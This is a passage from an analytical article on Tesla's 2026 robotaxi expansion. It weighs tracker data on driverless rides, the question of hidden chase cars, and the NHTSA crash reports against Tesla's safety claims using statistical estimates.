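Tesla extended the service to Dallas and Houston on April 18. Tesla said in its second-quarter update, quoted by the electric-vehicle news site EVWire, that it had also enlarged the driverless area in Austin and started driverless rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. The Bay Area cars still had drivers.

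The counts jumped in August. McKanna told The Verge that riders had logged 170 trips in 54 cars in Austin over two weeks, all without a monitor aboard. Cars that the tracker had listed as supervised were now giving rides with the front seats empty. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that a week earlier the tracker had shown 28 active driverless cars across six markets.

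Part of the jump came from better data. Some of the tracker's numbers had been lagging, and more driverless cars appeared when McKanna revised the sources behind them. A few days later the site showed more than 150. *Unsupervised Tesla Robotaxis numbers in Texas spike ahead of the Cybercab launch* (Ro, 2026) reported that McKanna again attributed the sudden increase to how the site collects data. If the tracker was missing cars in early August, it may have been missing some in the spring too, so the earlier counts may be too low and the growth may have been steadier than they show.

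The 170 rides are better evidence than Moss's 54 because they came from many people in many cars. If they were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.8% of Austin rides still had a monitor. They weren't quite random, since people who use a tracker are mostly enthusiasts. The Next Web also disclosed that McKanna had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. But riders on Reddit and X were reporting the same thing, so the change in Austin was probably real. It came almost seven months after Musk announced rides without monitors.

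After that the service grew quickly. In early September, Fortune (2026) cited the tracker's count of more than 200 driverless Teslas in Texas and Florida. Tesla then began publishing weekly mileage. According to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla reported 438,000 miles with no monitor aboard in Austin for the week ending October 18, up 30% from the week before. Tesla's best week across all cities was 558,000 miles, compared with the 3.9 million a week that Waymo had averaged in the spring.

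On December 2 Tesla announced a total of 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla didn't make clear whether this includes miles with monitors aboard. The total now also covers the Cybercab, a two-seat Tesla with no steering wheel or pedals, which was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on December 10. At its shareholder meeting the day after the announcement, Tesla said there were more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). That number may include cars that had not yet carried anyone, because Tesla builds Cybercabs in Texas.

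### Whether the chase cars came back

Some reporters still suspected hidden supervision after January. Jalopnik wrote in the spring that the driverless cars "might still get tailed by a safety monitor in a separate car". In August The Next Web warned that a car with nobody in front could still have a remote operator, and Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) accused Tesla of "smoke and mirrors" over remote drivers. None of the three articles cites a chase car sighting from after January, and the two from August don't mention chase cars. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the chase cars were gone, because these writers were looking for hidden supervision.

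By October, following every robotaxi would have taken roughly 560 chase-car drivers working 40 hours a week each, since 558,000 miles is about 22,000 hours of driving at an assumed average of 25 mph. Passengers would also have filmed the chase cars constantly. So Tesla was almost certainly not following its whole fleet, though it could still have followed a few cars, for example in a new city.

If chase cars reappeared, they most likely followed the early Cybercabs. Musk said on the January call that the Cybercab has no fallback and "either drives itself or it does not drive". An employee riding in one might have a stop button but can't steer, so a company that wanted human backup during tests would have good reason to put some of it in another vehicle, as Nuro did. Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*, reported on July 1 that Tesla was testing the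 Cybercab in Austin. Employees began taking rides in August, but it is unclear whether anyone followed those cars.

A chase crew would also be less help to a stuck Cybercab than to a stuck Model Y, because a Cybercab has no manual controls. Musk told shareholders in December that Tesla's staff move stuck Cybercabs remotely.

### The crash record with monitors aboard

The chase cars ran too briefly for crash figures to show whether they helped. If three robotaxis covered about 3,750 miles in those five days, the expected number of crashes is less than 0.1, even at the highest crash rate anyone has estimated for the service. Crash figures are more useful for judging whether Tesla's software was ready to drive without a safety monitor in the car or a chase car behind it.

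Companies must report certain crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. By mid-February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in about eight months of service, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Electrek's estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles is based on those 14. In March Electrek reported a fifteenth crash.

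There are several problems with the estimate:

- The mileage is partly guesswork. As Fortune explained, the miles after November were an estimate. If the true total was 1 million instead of 800,000, the rate falls to one crash per 71,000 miles.
- Fourteen is a small number. Chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, at 95% confidence.
- Tesla withheld the description of each crash as confidential, so at the time nobody outside could tell how many were the robotaxi's fault.
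- Monitors were aboard for nearly all of those miles and may have prevented some crashes.

The comparison with human drivers is also unreliable. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) cites an NHTSA figure of one crash per 500,000 miles, but this covers only police-reported crashes. People often don't call the police about a scraped bumper, while robotaxi companies have to report some crashes that small to the regulator. Tesla's figure for human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, is more comparable. EVXL estimated that human drivers crash about once per 200,000 miles when unreported bumps are included, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate roughly 3.5 times the human rate.

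Fortune (2026) quoted David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, as saying more cautiously that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is likelier to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. That is fair for robotaxis in general, but in Tesla's first eight months even the favorable end of the range, one crash per 105,000 miles, was worse than any of these human figures. The software was probably crashing more often than people do, even with monitors there to help. Electrek saw signs of improvement, with only one crash in October and one in November.

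### "Zero notable incidents"

On Tesla's first-quarter earnings call in April, Ashok Elluswamy said that the cars with no monitor had had "zero incidents", according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). If Tesla ran one car at a time for ten hours a day, as Electrek's March report might suggest, these cars covered only perhaps 22,500 miles in the first three months. A fleet that crashed once every 57,000 miles would have had a 67% chance of driving that far without a crash.

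On July 22, Elluswamy told investors that the driverless cars had gone 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026). The word "notable" was new to the claim, and Tesla has not defined it. Elluswamy said the reported incidents involved other road users hitting a stationary robotaxi.

Two federal reports from around June back this up, and both describe crashes that are hard to blame on the software. In Austin, an SUV driver trying to change lanes hit another car and then struck a robotaxi waiting at a red light. In Dallas, a driver hit a parked robotaxi. Nobody was riding in either Tesla and nobody was hurt, according to EVWire.

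Even if we accept Elluswamy's definition, zero notable incidents in 380,000 miles is weaker evidence than it sounds. If such incidents happen at random at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. The result is *rm* ≈ 3, so *r* is about 3 in 380,000, or one incident every 127,000 miles. The true rate could be far lower, but even at that rate Tesla would have had a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record.

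A related question is how often an ordinary driver would go the same distance without a crash. The website Live in the Future calculated 34.8%, which implies a human crash about every 360,000 miles. The answer depends heavily on which human figure is used:

| Assumed human crash rate | Chance of no crash in 380,000 miles |
|---|---|
| One per 200,000 miles (EVXL's estimate with unreported bumps) | 15% |
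| One per 229,000 miles (Tesla's figure for minor collisions) | 19% |
| One per 360,000 miles (implied by Live in the Future) | 35% |
| One per 500,000 miles (reported to police) | 47% |

None of these is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also favors Tesla, because the human figures include drivers who were hit while stopped, and Tesla had excluded such crashes from its own.

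A few weeks later, a passenger in Austin filmed the kind of mishap that is hard to classify when "notable" is undefined. The robotaxi could not get around a stretch of curb marked off with plastic posts. It crept forward, reversed, crept forward again and then drove through the posts with an audible thud. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) said in its headline that the car had "bulldozed its way out". Reddit users found the corner on Google Street View, which showed that the posts had been there since at least February 2024.

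The crash happened after the July call, so it doesn't contradict Elluswamy. Nobody was hurt, and Tesla could reasonably call it minor. But no other driver had hit the robotaxi, and it plainly hit something it should have avoided. We don't know whether a remote employee approved the maneuver. Someone in a chase car with a stop command would have been well placed to intervene, because the robotaxi was moving slowly and made more than one attempt before it hit the posts.

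On September 3 Tesla announced that its driverless cars had passed 1 million miles. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, noted that the total had risen sharply in only six weeks. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that Tesla made the announcement at an event for the Cybercab. A million miles without a notable incident would have been much better evidence, since it would rule out any incident rate above about one per 334,000 miles. But by then crash reports were accumulating.

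### Federal reports on cars with no monitor

The fullest count is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla that went through NHTSA's data in November. It lists 24 crashes of robotaxis with no monitor aboard: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, which works out to about one crash per 83,000 miles.

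That is somewhat better than one per 57,000 with monitors, but the difference could easily be chance, and the two groups of cars drove in different places at different times. The figures don't show that crashes became more frequent once the cars were on their own. It is harder to say how safe the driverless cars were compared with human drivers, because the 24 crashes include some in which someone drove into a stationary robotaxi.

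Motorhead argues that Tesla's record got worse, with crashes rising faster than miles, but its own numbers for the driverless cars suggest the opposite. Those cars had driven 380,000 miles by July 22 and probably around 450,000 by the end of that month, with nine crashes, or one per 50,000 miles. In August and September they drove about 1.5 million more miles and had 15 crashes, or one per 100,000 miles. The counts are too small to be confident that the record improved, and Tesla may file some reports late, but they don't show that it got worse.

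The sources conflict more seriously over injuries. According to Motorhead, one of the driverless crashes in August or September put somebody in the hospital. Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report on October 22. According to a summary by the Chinese news site DoNews, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) by October 18 with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. In December, Musk told shareholders that he knew of "zero injuries".

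They can't both be right unless Tesla counted differently, for example by leaving out people in other vehicles. The federal reports are better evidence because Tesla must file them by law, whereas DoNews published an automatically generated brief. One injury would matter more for Tesla's credibility than for the crash rate. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance. If that benchmark is fair, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had only about a 1 in 800 chance of having at most one. The benchmark may not be fair, since the robotaxis drive in areas Tesla chose and, according to DoNews, don't run between midnight and 6 a.m.

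Motorhead also found five crashes, three of them since January 22, in which a remote employee was driving the robotaxi. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the employee took over. A chase crew could have moved a stuck Model Y from the driver's seat instead, which might well have prevented some of those crashes.
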